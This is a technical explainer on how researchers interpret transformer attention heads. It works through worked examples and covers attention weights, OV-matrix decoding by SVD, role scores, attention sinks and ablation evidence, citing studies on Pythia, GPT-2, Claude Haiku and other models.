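# Interpreting What Attention Heads Encode When Their Tokens and Their Function Disagree

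## What an attention head reads, moves and writes

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) found an attention head in the language model Pythia-6.9B that affects answers naming organizations, although its weights decode to words about food, clothing and hobbies.

An attention head is a unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It copies information from some positions in a text to others and transforms it on the way. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers with 32 heads in each, and this section concerns L21H7, which is head 7 in layer 21. Training, not an engineer, determined what this head does, by adjusting its weights until the model as a whole predicted text well. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, therefore have to work out afterwards what the head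 contributes. They can list the words it attends to, translate its weights or its output into words, or measure which answers depend on it. These methods often give different results for the same head.

### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, some 50,000 entries. It predicts the next token. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. This embedding starts the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that computes nothing itself. Layers pass information to one another by adding to the stream and reading from it.

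Each layer has a set of attention heads that run in parallel, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The MLP block processes each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions. By the middle of the network, the vector at a given position may therefore contain much information from other positions, and the token there doesn't fully show what the vector contains.

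After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, with a share from every head and MLP block. Layer normalization complicates this by rescaling the stream before each component reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that operation into the neighbouring weights, but a scaling factor remains that varies from one vector to the next, so the shares are less exact than the addition suggests.

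Researchers often describe the content of a residual vector in terms of features, which are directions in the model's activations that each stand for one recognisable property, such as "this is the name of an aunt or uncle". Models seem to represent many more properties than their vectors have dimensions, so a single coordinate rarely means anything on its own. Researchers usually address this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few active directions out of a large dictionary. The dictionary is usually 16 to 128 times as large as the model's dimension, according to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

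### The equations of one head

A head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, project the residual vector $x_j$ at each position down to a much shorter query, key and value:

$$q_j = x_j W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The length of these short vectors is $d_{head}$, often 64 or 128, whereas the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The head then compares the query at a destination position $i$ with the key at every source position $j$ up to and including $i$. A mask rules out later positions. The result is a set of attention weights:

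$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\right)$$

For each destination, the weights are positive and sum to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ keeps the scores in a range where training works. Many recent models also rotate queries and keys, but not values, by an amount that depends on their position, so that the score depends on distance as well.

Finally the head averages the values using these weights, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, projects the average back up to the size of the residual stream:

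$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j W_O = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

The head's output is thus an attention-weighted sum of source vectors, each of which has passed through the OV matrix. The model adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at the destination. Although $W_{OV}$ is as wide and as tall as the stream, its rank cannot exceed $d_{head}$, so a head can read only a thin slice of each source vector and write only into a thin slice of the destination. (Elhage and colleagues, who treat vectors as columns, write the same product as $W_O W_V$, and so do many later papers.)

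### A three-token example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the text is "Nike makes new" and the residual stream has three coordinates. The head has $d_{head} = 1$, so its queries, keys and values are single numbers and dividing by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ changes nothing. $W_Q$ picks out the second coordinate, $W_K$ the first and $W_V$ the third. The destination is the last token, "new", whose query is 1.

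| Token | Residual vector | Key | Score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nike | (2, 0, 3) | 2 | 2 | 0.665 | 3 | 2.00 |
| makes | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.24 |
| new | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.00 |

Exponentiating the scores gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the weights. The last column adds up to 2.24. If $W_O$ is (0, 1, 1), the head writes 2.24 × (0, 1, 1) = (0, 2.24, 2.24) into the stream at "new".

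Suppose the unembedding vector for the token "shoes" is (1, 1, 0.5). Multiplying it by the head's output, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results gives 2.24 + 1.12 = 3.36. This is how much the head raises the logit of "shoes", with 2.99 coming from "Nike" and 0.37 from "makes". The probability of "shoes" relative to a token whose logit the head doesn't change therefore grows by a factor of $e^{3.36}$, or about 29.

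Reversing the sign of $W_O$ leaves every score and attention weight in the table unchanged, but "shoes" loses 3.36 instead of gaining it. Attention plots for the two versions would be identical, though one promotes the word and the other suppresses it. If $W_K$ is set to zero instead and $W_O$ is left as it was, all three tokens receive a weight of one third, the average value falls to 1.33, and "shoes" gains only 2.00. The head writes less, but still along (0, 1, 1), the only direction available to it. In a real head, the values at different positions point in different directions, so a shift in attention also changes the mixture of directions the head writes.

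The figure of 3.36 measures only the head's direct effect on the logits. Later heads and MLP blocks also read the altered stream and may amplify or cancel the change. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates a component's direct effect on the output from its indirect and total effects.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues built their framework on this division. The query and key weights form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what the head writes once it has attended somewhere. They call the two "completely separable" and support this with a thought experiment. Suppose we run a model once, record all its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has attention layers but no MLP blocks, the logits of the second run are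 a linear function of the input tokens, and the QK circuits are no longer involved. Training shapes both circuits together, so in practice they are likely to suit each other, but nothing in the architecture makes them concern the same subject.

In a model with a single attention layer, both circuits can be written as tables over pairs of tokens. Multiplying the QK weights by the embedding on both sides gives a table of how strongly any token attends to any other. Multiplying the OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a table of how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) bases its analysis of small models on the same two tables.

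The separation causes errors, which Elhage and colleagues observed in their one-layer models. A single head that helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Its QK circuit links "in" and "at" back to "keep", and its OV matrix links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". What the head writes after attending to "keep" depends only on "keep", not on the preposition.

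Larger models show the same split, though less cleanly. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined what they call a fuzzy induction head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. An ordinary induction head continues repeated text. If A was followed by B earlier, then at the next A the head attends to that B and raises its logit. The fuzzy head attended from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream", because its QK circuit matched the words by vowel sound. Its OV circuit copied the line break as a literal induction head's would, so only the QK matching was fuzzy.

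Conversely, attention can follow a similar pattern but move different content. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer model into simple parts and found that attention to the previous token uses non-overlapping subspaces on the OV side. Even an accurate statement that a head attends to the previous token is therefore an incomplete description of the head.

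An attention pattern shows where a head attends but not why. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) treats the QK circuit as the readable half of a head because anyone can plot this pattern, and the OV circuit as the opaque half. It is right about the OV circuit, since the coordinates of a value vector need not match anything a person can name, but the QK circuit is only partly readable. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambian features into the residual stream at "a", which a plot of the attention pattern would not show. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

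Features can supply some of the missing explanation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that an attention score before the softmax is a product of two residual vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position, and the pairs that contribute most indicate what the head was matching. These pairs explain the score at only one position, while the final weight also depends on the scores at all the competing positions.

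### Three descriptions of the same head

The attended tokens are the tokens at the positions a head gives the most weight. A researcher finds them by running text through the model and recording $A$. For the invented head above, the attended token is "Nike". This is observational evidence about the QK circuit on the sampled texts, and it doesn't show whether the attention affected the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which Jain and Wallace substituted very different attention patterns and obtained the same predictions.

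Decoded tokens come from the other circuit. The researcher takes a vector that the head writes, or could write, multiplies it by the unembedding and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This procedure is called the logit lens, and researchers usually mean the resulting list when they say what a head "encodes". The invented head's list would include "shoes". The vector can come from the head's output on a real text or from its weights alone. If it comes from the weights alone, the list does not show that the head writes in that direction on any text. Zhang and colleagues class the evidence as correlational. They also caution that the method assumes a head's output lies in the same space as the model's final vectors, an assumption that is less reliable inside an attention block than in the residual stream.

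The domain effect is the change in the model's behaviour that a researcher attributes to the head on one category of inputs, such as questions about organizations. One way to estimate it is to add up the head's direct share in the logits, as in the example, which is how Campregher and colleagues compared heads across categories. Another is to intervene by ablating the head, which means setting its output to zero or replacing it with something uninformative, such as its average over many texts, and then running the model again. The difference from the original run measures how much the model's behaviour depended on the head.

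Zhang and colleagues rate intervention as the strongest of these kinds of evidence for a causal claim, but it is resource-intensive and can introduce artifacts. Setting an output to zero may put the model in a state that never arises in normal use. Other heads may also compensate, which Kamath and colleagues suspect is why they had to alter so many heads at once to change a prediction. Even a well-measured domain effect does not identify the mechanism. A head can matter for questions about organizations because it supplies the right name, suppresses a wrong one, or writes something that a later head uses.

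The invented head attends to a company and writes a word for footwear. It might well show a domain effect on questions about companies and their products, and all three descriptions would be correct. The mismatch in L21H7 therefore does not prove that anyone misread the head. It could equally come from a poor decoding, or from a category that happens to coincide with something else in the prompts.

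## Describing a head by the tokens it attends to

Of the three descriptions, the attended tokens are the easiest to obtain, because a model computes every attention weight in an ordinary run and a researcher only has to save them. It is harder to turn millions of weights into a statement about the head that new text could prove wrong.

### From attention weights to a label

A researcher runs the model on a broad sample of text and records the head's attention pattern on each passage. Two rankings summarise the patterns, one of the tokens that attend most strongly as queries and one of the tokens that receive the most attention as keys. Role scores measure how closely the head fits a known type, such as a head that attends to the previous token. The researcher uses the rankings, the scores and the passages where attention is strongest to propose a label. The researcher then writes new inputs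 for which the label predicts a particular pattern and checks whether that pattern appears.

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool that plots a model's heads by layer or by any of several scores, so that unusual heads stand out, and lists each head's top query and key tokens. Anthropic's internal version also accepts typed sentences, but the open-source release does not. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) automates the labelling of heads by giving language models sample attention weights and having them write a program that reproduces the pattern.

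The sample has to be broad because a head's behavior on one task can be misleading. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 by its role in answering multiple-choice questions, but none of the head's strongest examples in general text were multiple-choice questions.

The first role scores were simple rules. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied small translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the half of the network that reads the source sentence. They labelled a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position, in practice the token just before or just after, at least 90% of the time. They labelled it syntactic if its largest weight picked out a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a baseline that always guessed the most common offset. The baseline matters because some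 related words usually stand at the same distance from each other. In one English–Russian model, the best head for linking verbs to their objects was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the baseline. The best head for linking nouns to their adjectives was right 74% of the time, but the baseline already reached 72%.

Other groups used other rules, and Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, complained that neither the scores nor the thresholds matched from one paper to the next. One paper had even trained an image classifier on pictures of attention patterns. They proposed a single score for every role. For each query token $i$, the researcher lists the set $S$ of tokens that a head with the role ought to attend to, and divides the average weight on those tokens by the average weight on all $n$ tokens. Because the weights sum to one, this simplifies to

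$$\text{bias}_i = \frac{n}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. If five tokens out of 100 together receive a weight of 0.30, the score is 6. Pande and colleagues worked on BERT, in which every token can attend to every other. In a model that masks later positions, $n$ should count only the visible tokens. Pande and colleagues also found that a few unusual sentences could inflate a head's mean score, so they assigned a role only when a statistical test showed that the mean exceeded the threshold, which is still a matter of judgement.

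That is still true of recent work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) computes several attention scores for each head, labels the head by the highest score that passes its threshold, and calls heads with no passing score diffuse. With new samples of inputs, 77–87% of heads kept their label. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) ranks heads by similar scores and finds that the previous-token and induction scores decline gradually, with no obvious gap at which to set a threshold.

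### The induction score

The most widely used role score identifies induction heads, which continue repeated text. Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, and let $P$ be the set of pairs $(i, j)$ in which position $j$ comes directly after an earlier copy of $t_i$. The induction score is the average attention weight over these pairs:

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j) \in P} A_{ij}, \qquad P = \{(i,j) : t_{j-1} = t_i,\; j \le i\}$$

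In "Aunt Sally arrived, and Aunt", the pair runs from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". A head that always attends this way scores 1.

Many researchers compute the score on random tokens, where only repetition can guide the head. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses a string of 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98. Luger and colleagues average the score over ordinary text instead. Either way, the score counts only exact token matches, so it can miss a head that matches rhymes or translations. Luger and colleagues found such heads mainly in the middle and later layers.

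Even the prefix-matching score doesn't have one fixed meaning. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses the name for attention to the earlier copy itself, which other papers treat as the mark of a duplicate-token head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which introduced the score, words its definition so that the target is the token before the earlier copy. Comparing published scores therefore requires knowing which position each one averages over. A high score also meets only half of the 2022 definition of an induction head, which must also raise the logit of the token it attends to.

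### Attention sinks

In many models, the first token of the text would top any list of attended tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that this token receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other common models. The survey defines an attention sink as a token that attracts far more attention than its content warrants. Typical examples are opening tokens, delimiters and words with little meaning.

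The usual explanation is that the softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, even when no token in the text is relevant. Training can solve this by giving one token that is always present a high attention score and a value vector close to zero, so that attending to it adds little to the head's output.

The invented head from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose a start token with a score of 5 and a value of 0 comes before "Nike makes new". Its exponentiated score is 148.4, against 11.1 for the three words together, so it takes 93% of the attention, and the attention on "Nike" falls from 0.665 to 0.046. The head now writes 0.16 × (0, 1, 1) instead of 2.24 × (0, 1, 1), and "shoes" gains 0.23 logits instead of 3.36. The start token would top the list of attended tokens, although everything the head writes still comes from "Nike" and "makes".

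For this reason, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the vector that the head actually moves:

$$\| A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} \|$$

They applied both measures to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Its heads gave high weight to punctuation and to the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the ends of its segments, but those tokens contributed little when measured by length. For the separator token, the weight and the length of the transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so its transformed vector tended to be shorter when it received more attention. Common words generally had short transformed vectors, but a word's frequency had almost no relation to the weight it received.

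Weighting by size also changes which heads look idle. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 language models, and tested each by setting the chosen heads' outputs to zero. On average, the researchers could remove more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on a broad multiple-choice benchmark within one percentage point. The size of a head's output identified inactive heads most reliably. Looking only for heavy attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of heads, partly because an inactive head can spread its attention over several tokens with small values.

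Whether a head is dormant can depend on the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes L16H25 in Llama 2-7B, which is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Zeroing its output made the model noticeably worse at predicting the code. A researcher who sampled only Wikipedia would have described it as a head that attends to a sink.

Not every attention sink is idle. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds in vision transformers, which process images. Some sinks had values less than a fifth of the normal size. Others had values of ordinary size, and heads used them to send the same vector to many positions at once. The two kinds had similar attention patterns, but zeroing the value changed little for the first kind and disrupted the model for the second. The result may not carry over in the same proportions to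 language models, but the check takes little compute. A large value can also have no effect if it points in a direction that no later component uses.

### A census of 1,024 heads

Oskin's *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (November 2026) measured how much of a language model's attention fits the standard labels. It sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B while the model read 2,048-token passages from four novels. Sinks received 60% of the total.

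| Where the attention landed | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The query's own token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content tokens 65 or more back | 18.4% |
| Function tokens 65 or more back | 17.3% |
| Induction and copying targets | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting and matching brackets | 5.8% |

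Half of this attention stayed within 64 tokens. Induction, which has received so much research, accounted for 3.4%.

Few heads specialised: Oskin classed 1,005 of the 1,024 as diffuse, and the median head gave its largest category 23% of its non-sink attention. The previous token was the top category for 214 heads, but calling all of them previous-token heads would leave most of their attention undescribed. Purity also depends on how wide the categories are. When Oskin merged the local categories into a single family, 191 heads became almost purely local. Because the census sorts mostly by distance and token type, a head that matches one kind of meaning wherever it occurs would look diffuse even though it is specialised.

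The 17.3% of attention on distant function tokens (commas, articles, newlines) fitted none of Oskin's twelve named operations. To test whether this attention helped prediction, Oskin took the 16 heads that carried most of it and built a rule that copied from the positions they attended to. The rule improved agreement with the model's own top prediction by at most 0.14 percentage points, less than rules that used no attention. A similar rule for 16 heads that attended to distant content added about 1.6 points. Oskin concludes that the function tokens act much like sinks, where heads put unneeded attention. That fits the short vectors Kobayashi and colleagues found for common words, but the census measures attention weights rather than the size of the vectors moved, and Oskin did not ablate any heads.

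### What the head was matching

A function token can also attract attention because of what its residual vector contains. QK attribution, the feature-pair method of Kamath and colleagues, can reveal this.

Let $d_a$ and $d_b$ be the feature directions that a sparse autoencoder finds at the query and key positions, with strengths $u_a$ and $w_b$. The sum over pairs is then:

$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_a \sum_b u_a\, w_b \left( d_a W_Q W_K^{\top} d_b^{\top} \right)$$

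The part in brackets depends only on the weights and measures how well this head matches feature $a$ in a query with feature $b$ in a key. The feature strengths come from the text. Adding terms for the biases and the autoencoder's reconstruction error makes the sum exact.

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5 a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two pairs of features stood out in the heads that carried "Sue" forward. A feature for "Mary" in the query matched a feature for "the token after Mary" in the key, and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles in the query matched the same feature in the key. The cross terms between the pairs were weak, so the heads were combining two independent matches. A list of attended tokens would have shown only that "Mary" attends to "Sue".

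Kamath and colleagues tested a similar account on a prompt about "Aunt Sally". When they removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from "Sally" on the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is better evidence than the list of pairs alone, which reflects any errors in the autoencoder and in the labels people give its features. In models that rotate queries and keys, the bracketed term also changes with the distance between the two tokens.

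### A head that attends to the odd one out

Luger and colleagues used all of these tools on a head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its top query and key tokens were mostly places, with some people and teams, so the obvious label would have been "places". The examples fit that label, but their details were puzzling. In one text, the head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for.

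The researchers therefore wrote sentences with one item that did not belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were in a certain country when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

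The head's QK circuit does this by reversing a similarity already present in the residual stream. The researchers computed a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city, subtracted the averages, and measured the cosine between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The mean cosine was −0.47 between a country and its own cities and +0.01 between a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, before the head's weights act, the mean between a country and its own cities was +0.17.

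The foreign city gets the most attention because the head lowers the scores of the matching cities, without raising the foreign city's own score. If four matching cities had scores of −2 and the foreign one a score of 0, the softmax would give the foreign city 65% of the weight. Luger and colleagues call this behaviour same-set suppression, referring to the suppressed attention scores. These tests don't show what the head writes.

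The results were less consistent on ordinary text, where some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places and others linked places in the same region. In the text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" attended to the word "a", which seemed at first to be another exception. But QK attribution showed that the leading pair of features was one for Ivory Coast in the query and one for Zambia in the key. The researchers traced the Zambia feature to an earlier head that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity and the only earlier word connected with the country.

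Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Replacing it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, gave 0.10, and the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. That median is well above the figure for Zambia, as expected under suppression, but less than a third of the original weight, so something more specific to Ivory Coast probably contributed. Luger and colleagues say they have isolated only part of what the head does.

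### Whether attention predicts an effect

A correct account of what a head attends to doesn't show whether the model's answers depend on that attention. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (September 2026), Maka, Semerci and colleagues separated three claims that people often conflate: that a head attends to some relation between tokens, that the task needs this attention, and that more of it would help. They tested translations that depend on context, such as the German pronoun for "it", whose gender depends on an earlier noun. They intervened by fixing the weight a head gives to a chosen relation at any value from 0.01 to 0.99.

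In the translation model EuroLLM 1.7B, L14H9 attended strongly from the ambiguous word in the translation to the corresponding word in the source. Raising this attention did not improve accuracy, and lowering it caused no significant drop, as it should have if the head was already attending as much as was useful. The same was true of L24H9 for a different relation. But making L21H15 attend to the source word raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points from a baseline of 83.1%. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads duplicate the work of heads like L14H9 and L24H9. If so, changing one head at a time can show that the model doesn't need that head's attention, but not that the attention is useless.

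In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed every head at once in several small models, raising the attention that function tokens received by 16–24%. GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model predicted no better, a larger LLaMA model may have predicted worse, and gains and losses roughly cancelled in a fourth model. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only over short distances, but some of the null results concern longer ones.

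Khan, P and Shaik make the most direct comparison in *Deneb-Vritra* (November 2026). They studied Laya, a model that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. When they swapped the names, one version of the model followed the misplaced name in 67% of cases. They replaced the output of each of the model's 448 heads in turn with that head's average output, and measured how far the wrongly named option's score fell relative to the correct option's. They also recorded how strongly each head attended to an option's name from the marker token where the model reads its decision.

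| Head | Effect of ablation (logits) | Attention from marker to name |
|---|---|---|
| L16H3 | 3.81 | 71.8% |
| L15H4 | 3.70 | 0.0% |
| L0H5 | 2.62 | 0.0% |
| L12H8 | 2.37 | 0.4% |
| L13H4 | 2.18 | 51.3% |

In 16 of the 20 most influential heads, less than 3% of the marker's attention went to the name. L16H1, the head with the most attention on the name (74.8%), was not among the 20. Across all 448 heads, the rank correlation between attention to the name and effect was 0.01.

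Attention was more informative about layers than about individual heads. Across groups of four consecutive layers, attention to the names correlated at 0.73 with the effect of blocking it, although there were only 13 groups and they overlapped. Blocking attention from the markers to their names in layers 14 to 17 cut the rate at which the model followed the wrong name from 67% to 16%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the original options. Information from the names therefore did reach the markers, through many heads at once.

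The table covers only attention from the marker to the name, but ablation removes a head's output at every position, so a head such as L15H4 can matter without attending from the marker to the name. It may act on the name tokens before the markers attend to them, or pick up information about the name from somewhere else. The ranking used only 80 questions, so the figures for individual heads are uncertain, and the results come from one model, Laya, in which tokens can attend in both directions. Still, a researcher who had chosen heads by their attention to the names would have missed most of the 20 that ablation ranked highest.

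## Decoding a head's weights into tokens

The tokens a head attends to depend on which texts a researcher samples, but its OV matrix is fixed after training. A researcher can therefore decode the matrix into tokens without running the model, although the head may never write some of those tokens on real text.

To decode a head's weights into tokens, researchers either split the OV matrix into separate directions and list the tokens closest to each, or score pairs of tokens by how much attending to one would raise the logit of the other.

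### Splitting the OV matrix into directions

In Pythia-6.9B, an OV matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, but its rank is at most 128, the length of the head's value vectors. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites such a matrix as a sum of simple parts, here at most 128:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each $u_k$ and $v_k$ is a column vector of length 1. The $u$ vectors are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v$ vectors. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are never negative, and by convention the largest comes first. Multiplying a source vector $x$ by the matrix shows what each part does:

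$$x\,W_{OV} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x\,u_k)\,v_k^{\top}$$

The head measures how far $x$ extends along the read direction $u_k$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_k$, and writes that amount along the write direction $v_k$.

To decode a write direction, the researcher multiplies $v_k^{\top}$ by the unembedding and sorts the vocabulary by score. This is the logit lens applied to a weight instead of an activation. To decode a read direction, the researcher multiplies the embedding matrix by $u_k$, which scores how strongly each token's embedding would drive that part of the head. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

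Both ends of each sorted list matter. A source vector that points along $-u_k$ makes the head write along $-v_k$, so tokens at the bottom of the read list pair with tokens at the bottom of the write list, just as the top tokens pair with each other. One singular direction can therefore connect two different pairs of themes, one for each sign. The choice of which end to call positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ together leaves their product unchanged.

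The two sides are easy to mix up. With row vectors, as here, $u_k$ is the direction the head reads from and $v_k$ is the direction it writes to. The roles are reversed in papers that write the product as $W_O W_V$ and multiply column vectors. Anyone who decodes only one set of vectors, as Campregher and colleagues did for their Pythia heads, needs to check which set it is.

### A two-dimensional example

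Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates, the first for company names and the second for clothing, and a head has this OV matrix:

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A source vector $(a, b)$ becomes $(b, 3a)$, and the matrix has two singular directions:

| Singular value | Read direction | Write direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 0), company names | (0, 1), clothing |
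| 1 | (0, 1), clothing | (1, 0), company names |

A direction with a smaller singular value can contribute more to a head's output than one with a larger singular value, because the contribution also depends on the input. In this head, the direction with singular value 3 turns companies into clothing, and the one with singular value 1 turns clothing into company names. Suppose the head attends to a token whose vector is (0.2, 1.0), with 0.2 along companies and 1.0 along clothing. The first direction contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 along clothing, and the second contributes 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 along company names, so the head writes (1.0, 0.6). The second contributes more because the input contains five times as much of what it reads. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about image models in a footnote and adds that the attention scores matter too.

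Now suppose a researcher decodes only the write side. The lists are "clothing", with a singular value of 3, and "company names", with a singular value of 1. A different head, with the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

has the same singular values and the same write directions, so its lists are identical. This head copies clothing to clothing and companies to companies. Given the same source vector, it writes (0.2, 3.0). The researcher would call both of them clothing heads, although the original head writes about clothing mainly when it attends to a company.

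A one-sided list also does not show whether the head promotes or suppresses the words on it. If every entry of the original matrix changes sign, the head writes (−1.0, −0.6) and lowers the scores it used to raise. The singular values stay positive because the decomposition puts the minus sign into one of the two vectors. Clothing words still fill one end of the write list, so the reader needs the matching read list to tell whether a company name pushes the head towards that end or away from it.

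Another problem is that directions with equal singular values are not unique. If the 3 in the original matrix becomes a 1, both singular values are 1 and the table above is only one of many equally valid decompositions. In another, one direction reads and writes an equal mixture of companies and clothing, and the other reads and writes the difference between them. When two singular values are close but not equal, the decomposition is unique apart from the signs, but a small change in the weights can rotate the two directions into each other and change their token lists. Only the plane they span is stable. It therefore helps to print the singular values beside the token lists and read directions with close values as a group.

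### Token lists from GPT-2

Millidge and Black (2022) applied this kind of decoding to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, each with up to 64 singular directions. They unembedded one set of singular vectors for each head and read the top tokens for each vector. Many of these token lists had an obvious theme, and lists from the same head were often related. Those from L22H10 concerned writing, recordings, newspapers and social media, while those from L22H15 concerned performers, teams and other organizations. Matrices of random numbers produced no themes.

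Other heads were less consistent. Most of L22H8's directions were about places, but one was about computer operating systems. L22H3 had clear lists for cold weather, rain, hunting, the undead and dogs, but no common theme. Some of L22H2's lists contained punctuation, and others made no sense to the researchers.

The direction with the largest singular value was usually the least informative. It tended to have the most frequent tokens in the vocabulary at one end and the least frequent at the other, so decoding only that direction would often reveal nothing about the head's subject. The lists also became less coherent after about the thirtieth direction. For the directions in between, the two signs often showed two aspects of one theme, and sometimes opposites, such as fire and ice in L22H3. Near-equal singular values did not seem to be a serious problem, since the values in the head that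 was plotted fell off roughly exponentially with visible gaps, but this would have to be checked for any other head.

Millidge and Black's often-cited figure that 70–80% of singular directions are interpretable comes from a systematic count in MLP layers, not attention heads. They had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and warned that GPT-3 was biased towards finding a meaning. For heads, the evidence consists of the token lists themselves.

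Millidge and Black also tested some directions by deleting them, or subtracting $\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$ from the OV matrix. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", deleting the fire direction of L22H3 lowered the word's probability much more than deleting the head's other directions did. Deleting the ice direction raised it. This is evidence that a direction's token list reflects its effect on the model's output, at least for a word already on the list. Deleting one direction rarely changed the model's overall behavior, and they suspected that many layers do similar processing at once.

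### Whether singular directions match anything the model uses

SVD returns orthogonal directions for any matrix, but a model's features need not be orthogonal, and a head may handle more features than it has dimensions. A readable token list for an SVD direction is therefore weak evidence that the model treats that direction as a unit.

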